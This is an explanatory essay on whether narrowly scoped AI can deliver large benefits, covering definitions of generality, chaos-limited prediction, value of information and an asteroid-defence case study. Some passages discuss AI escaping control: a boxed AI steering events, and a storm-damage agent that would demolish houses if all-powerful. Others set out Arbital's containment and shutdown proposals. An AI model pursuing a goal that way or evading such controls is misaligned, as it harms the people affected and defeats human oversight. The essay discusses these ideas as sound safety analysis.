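# Can narrowly scoped AI deliver large benefits?

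## What makes an AI narrow, general or omniscient

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many kinds of tasks they can do. A chess engine only plays chess. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can translate a letter, write a computer program and explain a tax form, although nobody built it specifically for any of these tasks. Several large companies want to build a system that matches people at nearly everything. It is an open question whether an AI must know a great deal about everything, or be able to do nearly everything, before it can greatly improve human welfare.

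People dispute whether narrow AI can deliver large benefits because many of the worst risks come with broad capabilities. The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants governments to block AI that combines autonomy, generality and greater-than-human intelligence. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that such AI could concentrate power in a few hands, spread the ability to make weapons of mass destruction and escape human control, and that AI tools could provide the benefits its builders promise. The builders see it differently. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, one of these builders, expect general AI to bring transformative benefits along with the risk of serious harm to humanity. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) lists the usual hopes of faster science, higher productivity and help with humanity's most pressing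 problems.

If narrow systems could deliver nine-tenths of those hopes, the remaining tenth would have to justify all the extra risk of general systems. But holding back, as Aguirre proposes, would mean losing a great many cures and inventions if narrow systems could deliver only a tenth. Aguirre thinks that for nearly any discrete, well-defined task a person can do, engineers could probably construct a score and train a narrow system to beat people at it. The words "discrete" and "well-defined" are important limits, since "cure Alzheimer's disease" does not come with a score. What he calls Tool AI can also include a general-purpose model of roughly human ability, provided that people keep firm control of it.

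### The terms

A **narrow AI** is competent at one task or a small family of tasks, and it has to be rebuilt or retrained to do anything else. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) offers a practical test, which is whether a person usually has to reprogram or reconfigure the system when the setting or specification of its job changes a little. Aguirre adds that a top chess program makes moves no human could foresee, but it will not generally do anything except play chess.

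A **general-purpose model** learns from very broad data, and people can use it for many unrelated tasks without rebuilding it. Whether a system is narrow depends on what it can do once trained. Language models are trained largely on one task, predicting text, but doing that well across everything people write about takes many different abilities, so the resulting system is broad. Aguirre rejects the view that this single training task makes language models narrow, and he seems right.

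**Artificial general intelligence**, or AGI, matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on which people and how many tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of one well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities, taken from the psychology of human intelligence and worth 10 percent each, and gives GPT-5, then OpenAI's flagship model, 57 percent. Aguirre's "full" AGI has to work at or above the level of top experts in essentially every field, which no human does. He also mentions leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. Someone who claims that a benefit requires AGI may therefore mean that it requires the breadth of one educated adult, or that it requires expert ability in essentially every field, which is much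 harder to defend.

A **superintelligence** is far better than the best people across nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition most writers follow, also allowed for a **domain-specific superintelligence**, which has that lead in only one field. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) gives two examples: Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level.

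**Omniscience**, the limiting case, means knowing every fact, including facts about the future. The nearest thing to it in AI theory is probably AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described mathematically. AIXI could learn any pattern that a computer program could generate, and in theory it would choose the best action in any environment of that sort. No real machine can run it because it is uncomputable, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats it only as a theoretical benchmark. Even AIXI is not omniscient, because it has to observe before it can predict. It starts out not knowing which possible world it is in, so it may know very little at first despite being able to learn anything.

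Humans are far from either ideal. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) even denies that human intelligence is general. It argues that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player in history, is not objectively good at chess, because programmers can easily write software that plays far better. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. They hold that a brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that time, memory and attention are always finite, and that within those limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

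They then conclude that an AI need not be general to be extremely useful, because humanity is quite useful without being general. This works well against the view that large benefits require universal competence, but it does little against the view that they require *human* breadth, because people, despite their blind spots, are enormously broader than a chess program. It is also odd to call the paper's recommended "superhuman adaptable intelligence" specialised, since it would be able to learn to beat people at any task people can do.

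The strongest systems in 2026 are general-purpose models. Goldfeder and colleagues describe language models and related multimodal models as the dominant design at the front of "general" AI, a trend they regret, and note that some researchers already claim that AGI has arrived. Specialised systems are still widely used. Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Aguirre points to speech recognition, image processing and news feed algorithms.

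### Four lines of scope

"Narrow" can refer to four separate limits on a system: what it knows, what tasks it can do, what it may act on, and how much it changes. How well it performs within those limits is a separate question. For this reason, *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind proposal for grading progress towards AGI, rates performance separately from generality. On its scale, AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is narrow but ranks as a "virtuoso", while the chatbots of that period were general but only "emerging", about level with an unskilled person.

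Morris and colleagues sort systems into just two categories, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think that breadth comes in degrees, and they rate it from 0, for a system that can perform no task, to 5, for one that can do everything the human mind can. They give AlphaGo a 1, a Waymo self-driving car a 2 because driving involves a set of related tasks, and ChatGPT-3.5 a 3 because it works in several largely unrelated domains.

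The same two researchers also score "efficacy", which combines how much an agent can change with where it works: in a simulation, in the real world through human intermediaries, or directly in the physical world. On this score the order reverses, with the car at 4 and the chatbot at 2, so a system that handles a narrower range of tasks can have a larger effect. A car that makes a mistake can kill a pedestrian, whereas ChatGPT-3.5 could affect the world only through a person who read its answer. They offer these scores as heuristics, and a different weighting would move some of them, but it is hard to imagine a sensible one that would put the chatbot above the car.

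The things a system may act on can change while everything else about it stays the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, scores 3 for generality, the same as ChatGPT-3.5, but tools such as control of a web browser raise its efficacy to 3 as well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that one underlying model can have very different profiles, depending on the tools people attach to it and the setting they put it in.

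Knowledge is also separate from generality. In the 2025 test by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 earned 9 of the 10 points for general knowledge, about the level of an educated adult, but none for storing new memories, which every educated adult does daily.

Four examples show how the lines combine.

| System | What it knows | What it can do | What it may act on | What it changes directly | Strength in its field |
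|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | The rules, and what makes a position good | Play chess | A board in software | The result of a game | Far above any human |
| Protein-structure predictor | Protein sequences and known structures | Predict a protein's shape | Nothing; it returns a file | Nothing, until a biologist uses the file | Far above any human |
| General language model told to do only bookkeeping | Something about nearly every subject | Many unrelated tasks | One firm's accounts | That firm's books | Uneven; good at much of the work |
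| General agent with internet access | Something about nearly every subject | Many unrelated tasks, including long series of actions online | Whatever it can reach online | Possibly a great deal | Uneven; varies from task to task |

### Three ways of being narrow

The chess engine and the protein predictor are **narrow by construction**, meaning they lack the knowledge or ability to do anything else. Shah and colleagues credit AlphaFold with an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any human's, but that understanding is useless for writing an email. An instruction or an ordinary malfunction won't make a chess engine write one either.

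The bookkeeping model is **narrow by instruction**. It can still write poems, give medical advice and produce computer code, some of it possibly harmful. Only a line of instructions, or some extra training, restricts it to bookkeeping. This limit applies to one deployment, and another customer may deploy the same model without it.

The agent with internet access has neither limit. Its owner could cut the connection, which would limit what it may act on without changing its knowledge or abilities. Or the owner could try to make it **narrow by objective**, which means leaving the system as capable as before but giving it a goal that penalises effects beyond the task. An agent booking a flight, for example, would lose points for every file it deleted, account it opened or message it sent that the booking did not require. Writing a penalty that does this reliably is a hard problem.

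These are easy to confuse. A person who calls narrow AI safe probably has something like the chess engine in mind, while a company that advertises a "specialised" assistant may well be selling the bookkeeper. Evidence that chess engines stay within their limits is almost no help in predicting whether the bookkeeper will.

### What counts as a large benefit

The size of an AI's benefits has to be measured separately from the size of its direct effects. The protein predictor does not act on the world directly, and any good it does comes through the laboratories that use its output. A "large" benefit can mean at least three things.

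The most modest kind of large benefit is **saving many lives or much money in one field**. A program that helped doctors find tumours earlier would qualify if it noticeably reduced deaths across a country, even if it changed nothing outside medicine.

A much more demanding standard is **a change in the growth rate of the whole economy**, which even a big one-off gain would not meet. If an invention raises output by 5 percent once, an economy that grows at 2 percent a year ends up about two and a half years ahead of where it would have been, and stays that far ahead. If growth itself rises from 2 to 4 percent, the economy doubles in about 18 years instead of 35, and the gap keeps widening. Shah and colleagues find a more extreme version plausible, in which AI automates research and development, the research yields more AI systems and more efficient ones, and those automate still more research.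 Kasirzadeh and Gabriel caution, drawing on the economics of technology, that a general technology transforms a society only if it also keeps improving, spreads through the economy and prompts other inventions that build on it.

Another large benefit is **preventing a global catastrophe**. Shah and colleagues use "severe harm" for AI incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity, a standard that an asteroid or a pandemic could also meet. A system provides this benefit by making such a disaster less likely. If a disaster would kill a billion people, and a system cuts its chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, the system saves half a million lives on average.

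A system could meet one of these standards without meeting the others. For example, one that only found and tracked asteroids might help prevent a catastrophe without affecting economic growth. The standards also require different evidence. Clinical trials and death records can show whether a medical program saves lives, and growth statistics would eventually show a faster economy. A prevented catastrophe leaves no such record, so the case for a system that prevents one has to rest on estimates of how likely the disaster was and how much the system reduced that likelihood.

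## Why a useful system does not need to know everything

None of these benefits obviously requires a system that knows everything, or anything close to it. The argument that limited knowledge could be enough has three premises:

1. Omniscience is physically out of reach.
2. A decision needs only the facts that could change it.
3. For many valuable decisions, those facts are few.

If no system can know everything and the important facts are few, an AI could do a great deal of good while knowing almost nothing about most subjects. The first claim is close to certain, but the second is much weaker because it holds only for some decisions, and people can't always tell in advance which ones.

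### Laplace's predictor and the reply from chaos

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the state of every object at one instant, and could do the necessary calculations. For such an intelligence, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". If Laplace is right, only ignorance and slow calculation prevent people from predicting the future perfectly, and a sufficiently intelligent machine could get steadily closer to doing so.

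Heninger and Johnson (2023) answer Laplace with chaos theory in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. Even if the world is deterministic, which they leave open, Laplace's predictor needs its exact starting state. An approximate state is not enough when a system is chaotic, because small errors grow exponentially. Some error is always present, since instruments have finite precision, computers round their numbers, and outside forces disturb the system. Better equipment can reduce some of these errors, but no amount of intelligence can remove the atomic-scale uncertainty guaranteed by Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

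A short formula gives the forecast horizon, which is how far ahead a prediction stays usable:

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Here δ₀ is the initial error, Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, and λ is the rate at which errors grow. If errors double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day, and each halving of the initial error adds two days to the forecast. Measurements a thousand times better would add about 20 days, and a million times better about 40.

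Heninger (2023) gives the example of pinball, where the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. An initial error the size of an atom grows as large as the disks after 12 bounces. A player who measured the ball's position five times more precisely could predict one more bounce.

How far ahead people can predict varies enormously between subjects. Astronomers can calculate most asteroids' orbits decades ahead, for example. Even within a chaotic system, some things stay predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next October, but the average rainfall for October is easy to estimate. Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic systems, even the averages change unpredictably.

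### Why the atmosphere is worse than the formula

The formula allows forecasts of any length if the measurements are good enough. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that this may not be true of the atmosphere, however good the measurements are. The climate physicist Tim Palmer explains the reasoning in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024), using a weather model that divides the air into boxes and treats the air in each box as uniform.

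Suppose a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes can forecast storms seven days ahead, given perfect observations. Halving the size of the boxes lets it represent smaller swirls of air, but errors in small swirls grow faster than errors in large ones. If they grow twice as fast, the finer model gains only 3.5 days. Halving the boxes again gains 1.75 days, and so on. The total is 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + ..., which never exceeds 14 days, even with an infinitely powerful computer.

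Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, explain that the simple formula holds only while the errors are smaller than the velocities of the smallest swirls, which are far below anything a weather model could resolve. They estimate that keeping errors that small for one turn of the largest swirls would require shrinking the initial error by a factor with more than 13,000 digits. The random motion of molecules would swamp the measurement long before it became that precise. For errors of realistic size, the forecast horizon is roughly the time the largest swirls take to turn over, however good the measurements are. They checked the growth of errors in a simplified mathematical model of turbulence, not in real air.

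The two-week limit on weather forecasts is an estimate. When Palmer wrote in 2024, nobody had proved that the equations of fluid motion imply a finite limit. Lorenz (1975) pointed out that the theory guarantees that predictability will decay, but not how quickly, so researchers have to estimate the rate with models. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), ran a physics-based model with smaller and smaller initial errors. The forecast horizon lengthened steadily until the errors were about a tenth of today's, then levelled off at 12 to 13 days.

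Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted. They adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its forecasts matched the actual weather of 2020. With these conditions, its forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed practically useful for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33. But the method requires knowing the outcome in advance, and Vonich and Hakim say they can't yet find such starting conditions in real time. Some of the gain also came from compensating for GraphCast's own faults. At four days, the adjustments cut GraphCast's error by 62 percent, but the same adjustments cut a different AI model's error by only 21 percent.

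Selz and Craig found that none of the AI weather models they tested, including GraphCast, reproduced the rapid growth of tiny errors in a physically consistent way. This makes such models unreliable evidence on whether the two-week limit on forecasting exists. Vonich and Hakim suggest that the missing growth may not be a flaw, because small-scale errors might only weakly affect large weather patterns. The two-week limit still looks more likely, but even a forecaster who could see 33 days ahead would be far from Laplace's predictor.

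### What a fact is worth

A system that can't know everything may not lose much, because most facts would make no difference to what it or its users do. Decision theorists have a standard way to measure this, the **expected value of perfect information**:

E[max u] − max E[u]

The letter u stands for how good an outcome is, and E for an average weighted by probability. The left-hand term is what a person gets on average by learning the truth before choosing the best action. The right-hand term is what the person gets on average by choosing the action that is best on average, without learning more. The difference is the most that anyone should pay for information before choosing.

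Suppose a storm will hit a warehouse with probability 0.2. Without protection, the storm would cause a loss of 100. Protection costs 10 and prevents the whole loss. Doing nothing loses 20 on average and protecting loses 10, so an owner with no forecast should protect. An owner with a perfect forecast would pay for protection only when a storm was coming, and would lose 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average. The perfect forecast is therefore worth 10 − 2 = 8. Also knowing the position of every molecule in the storm would be worth nothing more, because the owner would make the same choice.

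The same goes for some knowledge that sounds highly relevant. Protecting the building is worthwhile whenever the chance of a storm is above 10/100, or 0.1. News that raises the chance from 0.2 to 0.9 doesn't change the owner's decision, because both are above 0.1.

An imperfect forecaster can be valuable, but only if the forecasts are good enough to change what someone does. One who warns of 90 percent of storms, and gives false alarms in 10 percent of calm periods, is worth 5.4 to this owner, about two-thirds of the value of perfect foresight. One who warns of 60 percent of storms, and gives false alarms in 20 percent of calm periods, is worth nothing. When this second forecaster gives no warning, the chance of a storm is still 11 percent, which is high enough that the owner should protect the building whether or not the forecaster gives a warning.

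Aid agencies already work this way. Palmer describes how they used to wait for a disaster to strike before sending food, medicine and shelter, because single forecasts were too unreliable. Meteorologists now typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions to estimate the probability of extreme weather. The agencies weigh costs against benefits and set a threshold beforehand. If the probability passes it, they send supplies in advance, without knowing whether the storm will come.

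However, facts that are worthless separately can be valuable together. If a safe has an alarm and a two-digit code, knowing one digit may not justify even one attempt to open it, but knowing both would. A designer who tests facts one at a time and drops each one that makes no difference could discard both digits.

A narrow system needs a decision that depends on few *kinds* of facts, though the facts themselves can be numerous. The aid agency's decision depends on little more than one number, but producing that number takes measurements from all over the world and a model of the entire atmosphere. The facts the weather model needs are nearly all of the same kind, and it can do without contract law, French and the history of medicine. Many valuable decisions fit this description, including many in weather forecasting and protein science. Other decisions depend on many kinds of facts. A government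 deciding whether to close its schools during an epidemic has to consider virology, family incomes, teachers' contracts and what parents will put up with.

### Steering instead of predicting

Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos makes omniscience impossible and also limits some abilities, so that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) mentions the kind of story they have in mind, in which an AI locked in a box makes a remark that slightly changes someone's tone of voice in their next conversation, setting off a chain of events that no human could have understood. Chaos probably rules out this sort of planning, but critics reply that it rules out much less than Heninger and Johnson suggest.

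One reply is that an agent can often control what it cannot predict. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, a rod hanging from another rod, which can swing chaotically. A fast vibration forces it into a steady upright position, where its position is predictable. Pinball players do something similar when they keep the ball out of the parts of the table where it bounces unpredictably. Heninger treats this avoidance as a sign that skill is limited, but a commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* replied that control usually consists of avoiding trouble.

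People can also prepare for whatever happens, as they do when they build roofs and store grain. The warehouse owner reduced the average loss from 20 to 10 by buying protection, without any forecast. Perfect foresight would reduce it further to 2, so more than half of the possible gain required no prediction beyond a rough idea of how common storms are.

But whoever steers the pendulum has to keep vibrating it to hold it upright, and nobody has a comparable way to hold the atmosphere still. An AI that makes up for missing knowledge by steering needs to act on more of the world, and limits on that may be among the ones people most want to keep. Preparation is usually safer, because people can do it themselves.

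The other reply is that an AI could be far from omniscient and still far more capable than people. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that chaos limits human planning too, yet humans achieve a lot. Showing that a superintelligence could do little more would require showing that people have already found nearly all of the predictable structure in the world, and there is no good reason to believe that. Heninger and Johnson accept that many tasks leave ample room to exceed human ability. Chess engines already outplay people. A million tireless copies of a good biologist would probably transform medicine even if none could forecast next month's weather.

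These replies refute the claim that chaos makes advanced AI harmless or useless. They don't change the fact that omniscience is impossible. If anything, they support the case for limited systems, because they show how much an agent can achieve with very incomplete knowledge.

### Not knowing which facts matter

Although no system needs to know everything, a narrow system may still not know enough, because even when a decision depends on only five facts, somebody has to identify those facts.

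The formula for the value of information can't identify missing events, because it starts from a fixed list of possible events, their probabilities and the available actions. If the warehouse stands below a crumbling dam that nobody listed, the formula still gives 8 as the value of perfect information. That answer is correct for the problem the owner described, but it leaves out the risk that a flood will destroy the building.

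In 1969 the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a version of this difficulty called the **frame problem**, which is how to tell a logic-based program what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged fact. Moving a cup does not change the colour of the walls, but a purely logical program can't assume this. Philosophers later asked a broader question, often called the **relevance problem**: how can anyone pick out the facts that matter without first examining all the facts that don't?

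The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated this problem with three imaginary robots. The first has to rescue its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon. The second robot is designed to work out the side effects of its actions, and it is still proving that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls when the bomb goes off. The third is designed to sort relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, identifying thousands of consequences to ignore, when the bomb goes off.

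Narrow systems mostly avoid the problem of deciding which facts matter because their designers have solved it beforehand. The rules of chess determine which facts matter, and physics largely does the same for weather forecasting. In medicine, the problem is harder. A program that calculates the dose of a drug from a patient's weight, age and kidney function may do this better than any doctor until it gets a patient who takes St John's wort, a herbal remedy that weakens many drugs. The program has no place to enter the remedy, so it will return a dose that may be wrong, without any warning. This is one of many ways in which narrow systems fail on unfamiliar cases.

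A doctor might have thought to ask about herbal remedies, and so might a general-purpose model that has read widely about them. This is a good argument for breadth. Broad knowledge protects against having made the wrong list, and its value depends on how often the list is wrong, which differs from field to field. But the AI itself doesn't need to have that knowledge. An attentive pharmacist working with a narrow program may catch the same mistake, if they have time to look.

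### The omnipotence test

Omniscience has a different use in AI safety, as a thought experiment for testing a design. Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* describes a test in which we imagine that an AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. If the result would be a disaster, the design has a bug, even if nobody expects the AI to ever become that powerful.

Suppose an AI agent's only goal is to minimise storm damage in a coastal town. With modest knowledge and powers, it sends warnings and orders sandbags, but with unlimited ones, it might remove the people and demolish the houses to leave nothing for a storm to damage. The limited agent is harmless only because it lacks the knowledge or means to do this.

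Arbital argues that an AI system should be designed to stay safe even if it were omniscient, although omniscience is impossible. If NASA's engineers learned that a certain alignment of four planets would crash their code and blow up a rocket, they would fix the code even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years, because a failure in one strange case usually exposes a more general flaw. People are also bad at guessing what an advanced system will be unable to work out, so its safety should not depend on their guesses.

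Arbital recommends designing an AI to pause whenever it gains an ability its programmers have not approved, and giving it a list of permitted kinds of plan instead of a list of forbidden ones. If only certain plans are forbidden, the AI gets more dangerous with every new option it discovers, whereas a permitted list keeps it from using new options until someone allows them. Physical barriers, such as a metal cage that blocks radio signals, are still worthwhile as a second line of defence.

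A commenter on the proposal asked whether an AI made of many parts must stay safe even if one part became omniscient and the others did not. He thought this was ambitious, and saw little need for it if designers can say fairly precisely how large a gap between the parts is tolerable. The reply was that the AI should detect when one part gets too far ahead, then limit that part or shut down. But this only works if the AI can reliably measure its own abilities, including abilities nobody has seen before, and the proposal does not explain how it would.

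The test is for agents meant to act in the real world, so it hardly concerns a chess engine, since knowing more would only make it better at chess. It matters much more for a capable agent told to keep to one task. Such an agent may already know a lot about other things, and anything more it learns could show it new ways to cause harm.

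## Planetary defence as a limited task

Planetary defence means finding asteroids that might hit the Earth and deflecting any that will. Success could prevent a catastrophe, yet the task depends on only a few kinds of facts, mainly where an asteroid has been and when, and how gravity will move it next. If narrowly scoped AI can deliver a large benefit anywhere, it should be able to here.

Narrowly scoped systems can deliver large benefits in planetary defence by doing the calculations. But most of the software does ordinary calculation that few people would call AI, and people still do much of the work.

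| Step | What it needs | Software | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding moving points | Images of the same patch of sky at different times | Image subtraction, plus machine learning to reject false detections | Which doubtful detections to report |
| Linking points into orbits | Positions, times and the law of gravity | Ordinary calculation | Which uncertain links to accept |
| Computing the chance of impact | The orbit, its uncertainty and the pull of the planets | Ordinary calculation | Which observations to trust, and whom to warn |
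| Choosing a deflection | The asteroid's orbit, mass and structure, and the available rockets | Ordinary simulation, sometimes with machine learning to speed it up | Whether to act, and how |
| Guiding the spacecraft | Camera images during the approach | Ordinary image processing and control | The target, before launch |

### Finding asteroids and linking the sightings

A survey telescope photographs the same patch of sky several times in a night. Asteroids move against the background stars, so software can look for them by subtracting an older image from a new one. Much of what remains is junk, such as satellite trails, reflections and camera faults. Machine learning is useful here because nobody can write a rule for every kind of smudge. ATLAS, a NASA-funded network of small telescopes, uses neural networks to filter out the junk. In 2021 Amandin Chyba Rabeendran and Larry Denneau reported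 that the networks had cut the number of candidates astronomers had to check by 90 percent, while wrongly rejecting 0.4 percent of real asteroids.

On 27 December 2024 an ATLAS telescope in Chile detected an asteroid now called 2024 YR4, two days after its closest approach to Earth. Borzych (2025) recounts the follow-up in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA. Denneau, of the ATLAS team, sent the sighting to the Minor Planet Center, which collects asteroid positions worldwide, and its software automatically listed the object for other telescopes to check. Within hours, observatories in Arizona and Australia and an independent astronomer in Japan had confirmed it. The center's software then named the asteroid without human help, as it does for about half of new discoveries.

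One night's sightings of an asteroid show its direction and its speed across the sky, but give little information about its distance. Sightings from several nights can determine the distance if they all belong to the same object. Matching sightings from different nights is itself a hard problem when a telescope records thousands of moving points a night.

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile uses a program called HelioLinC, which involves no machine learning, to link sightings of the same asteroid. The program guesses how far an unknown asteroid is from the Sun and how fast that distance is changing. It uses this guess to turn each pair of sightings from one night into a trial orbit, then calculates where an object on that orbit would be on a common date. If the guess is about right, the positions calculated from pairs that belong to the same asteroid end up close together, and the program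 fits an orbit to those pairs and checks it against the sightings. Otherwise the positions scatter and the program tries another guess. In 2023 HelioLinC searched old ATLAS data and found a potentially hazardous asteroid about 180 metres wide that ATLAS's own software had missed.

Before Rubin opened, the world's observatories together found about 20,000 asteroids a year, according to Discover's *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Recently Spotted Around 11,000 Asteroids* (2026). Rubin's first images, from June 2025, contained more than 1,500 new ones. About six weeks of test observations then produced over 11,000 more, which the observatory announced in April 2026. Only 33 of these were near-Earth objects, which come within 1.3 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Astronomers expect the full survey to raise the known share of the larger near-Earth objects from 40 to 70 percent, according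 to Space.com's *The powerful new Rubin Observatory just found 11,000 new asteroids*.

People still check what enters the asteroid catalogue. Outside researchers can also search Rubin's data for asteroids, but under a new rule the Minor Planet Center will not consider their finds until Rubin's staff have vetted and approved them, according to Rubin Observatory's *Guidance for submitting Rubin (X05) Solar System discoveries to the MPC* (2026). A false asteroid in the catalogue wastes telescope time and can distort the calculated orbit of a real one.

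Rubin can't see every asteroid, however good its software is. It observes at night, so it has trouble with asteroids that spend most of their time near the Sun in the sky. It also has trouble with dark asteroids, which reflect little light. NASA is building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for asteroids by their heat. In May 2025, Borzych said it would launch in September 2027 at the earliest. He expects the two observatories to find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as existing surveys can.

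### How a probability rises and then collapses

Six numbers describe an asteroid's orbit. Analysts estimate them by least squares, choosing the values that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the asteroid's observed and predicted positions. Every observation has some error, so many slightly different orbits fit almost equally well.

The simplest way to get an impact probability is to draw a large random sample of these orbits, project each one forward under the gravity of the Sun and planets, and count the collisions. If 31,000 of a million orbits hit the Earth, the probability is 3.1 percent. Measuring the probability of a rare collision this way requires an enormous sample, so NASA's monitoring system, Sentry, uses a method published in 2021 that gives accurate probabilities with less computation. A European Space Agency (ESA) system called Aegis and an Italian one called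 NEODyS make the same calculation independently.

Within days of the discovery, all three systems found a chance of about 0.05 percent that 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. Such a chance usually vanishes with more observations, but this one kept growing. It passed 1 percent on 27 January 2025, which put the asteroid at level 3 on the Torino Scale, a rating from 0 to 10 based on an asteroid's size and chance of impact. No asteroid had reached that level since Apophis in 2004. On 18 February the chance reached 3.1 percent, the highest NASA had recorded for an object of this size or larger. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reported that it had fallen to 1.5 percent the next day. By 24 February it was 0.004 percent, and the International Asteroid Warning Network, which NASA coordinates, gave the all-clear in its *Final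 Notification* (2025).

The probability of impact rose even though the asteroid's course did not change. Its possible positions on the day of the encounter formed a long, thin line, and *2024 YR4* (2026), a paper about older images that may show the asteroid, explains that the probability rose because this line converged closer to the Earth.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the asteroid's possible positions are evenly spread along a line through the Earth. The Earth is about 13,000 km wide, but its gravity would pull in some asteroids that would otherwise narrowly miss, so for 2024 YR4 the target is about 17,000 km wide. If the line is 1.7 million km long, the Earth covers 1 percent of it. Better observations shorten the line to 550,000 km. If the Earth is still on it, the chance of impact rises to 3.1 percent. Further observations shorten the line again, and if the Earth is no longer on it,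 the chance falls to zero. A correct estimate of 3.1 percent should end this way 97 times out of 100.

In *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (2025), Davide Farnocchia, who calculates orbits at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, showed simulations of how future observations might change the probability of impact. He told colleagues in early February that it would probably drop below 0.1 percent, but in the worst case could first climb above 20 percent. This kind of forecast helps officials judge how alarmed to be by a rise that analysts already expect.

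The calculation was automatic, but the analysts had to use judgement in choosing its inputs. They excluded data from some observatories that had measured positions against outdated star catalogues, and gave less weight to measurements from others that gave no error estimates. Someone claimed to have found the asteroid in an image from 2018, but it would have been far too faint for that telescope. In late January the American centre put the chance at 0.5 percent, while the two European centres put it at 0.99 and 0.89 percent. The three teams met to find out why their results differed. They agreed that small differences were acceptable, but that their estimates should all cross 1 percent at the same time.

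Radar observations might have ended the alarm much sooner, but better software would not have. Radar measures an asteroid's distance very precisely, but only while the asteroid is close. NASA's Goldstone radar could last have observed 2024 YR4 around 29 December, just as the asteroid was reaching level 1. The larger Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico could have observed it after that, but Arecibo had collapsed in 2020. Lance Benner, a radar specialist at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, thinks such observations would probably have taken the asteroid off the risk list early on. Astronomers who measure asteroids' physical properties also had no automatic alert, and many of them heard about 2024 YR4 too late.

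People also decided what to do about the risk. IAWN has to warn the United Nations when an object wider than 10 metres has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting the Earth, and on 29 January 2025 it did so for the first time outside an exercise. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, a group of space agencies, has guidelines to start planning a deflection when an object wider than 50 metres has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting within 50 years. 2024 YR4 met all of these criteria. The agencies still chose to wait until it faded from view in the spring, because they would lose little time and might well learn that no action was needed. They were right, although the same decision would have looked much worse if the probability had risen to 20 percent.

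When the asteroid faded from view, it had about a 4 percent chance of hitting the Moon. In February 2026 astronomers found it again with the James Webb Space Telescope, and NASA (2026) ruled out a lunar impact as well. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) reports an orbit that passes the Moon at a distance of 22,900 ± 800 km and rules out any collision with the Earth over the next hundred years.

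### How hard to push

The easiest way to stop an asteroid from hitting the Earth is usually to change when it crosses the Earth's orbit. The Earth moves by its own width in about seven minutes, so an asteroid that arrives several minutes early or late will miss.

For a roughly circular orbit, the necessary push is easy to work out. Suppose a spacecraft speeds up an asteroid, travelling at speed v, by a small amount Δv. The extra energy makes the orbit larger by a fraction 2Δv/v. The time to complete an orbit grows with the orbit's size to the power 3/2, so it increases by a fraction 3Δv/v. Over a time t the asteroid would have travelled a distance vt, and it now falls behind by that fraction of it:

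displacement ≈ 3 × Δv × t

Pushing an asteroid forwards therefore makes it late. Moving it by one Earth radius (6,371 km) takes a change in speed of about 0.7 cm/s with ten years' warning, or about 7 cm/s with one year's. The formula is only a rough guide, especially for pushes within the last orbit or so, and the Earth's gravity increases the distance the asteroid has to move. But it shows why early detection is so valuable, since a push made ten times earlier can be ten times weaker.

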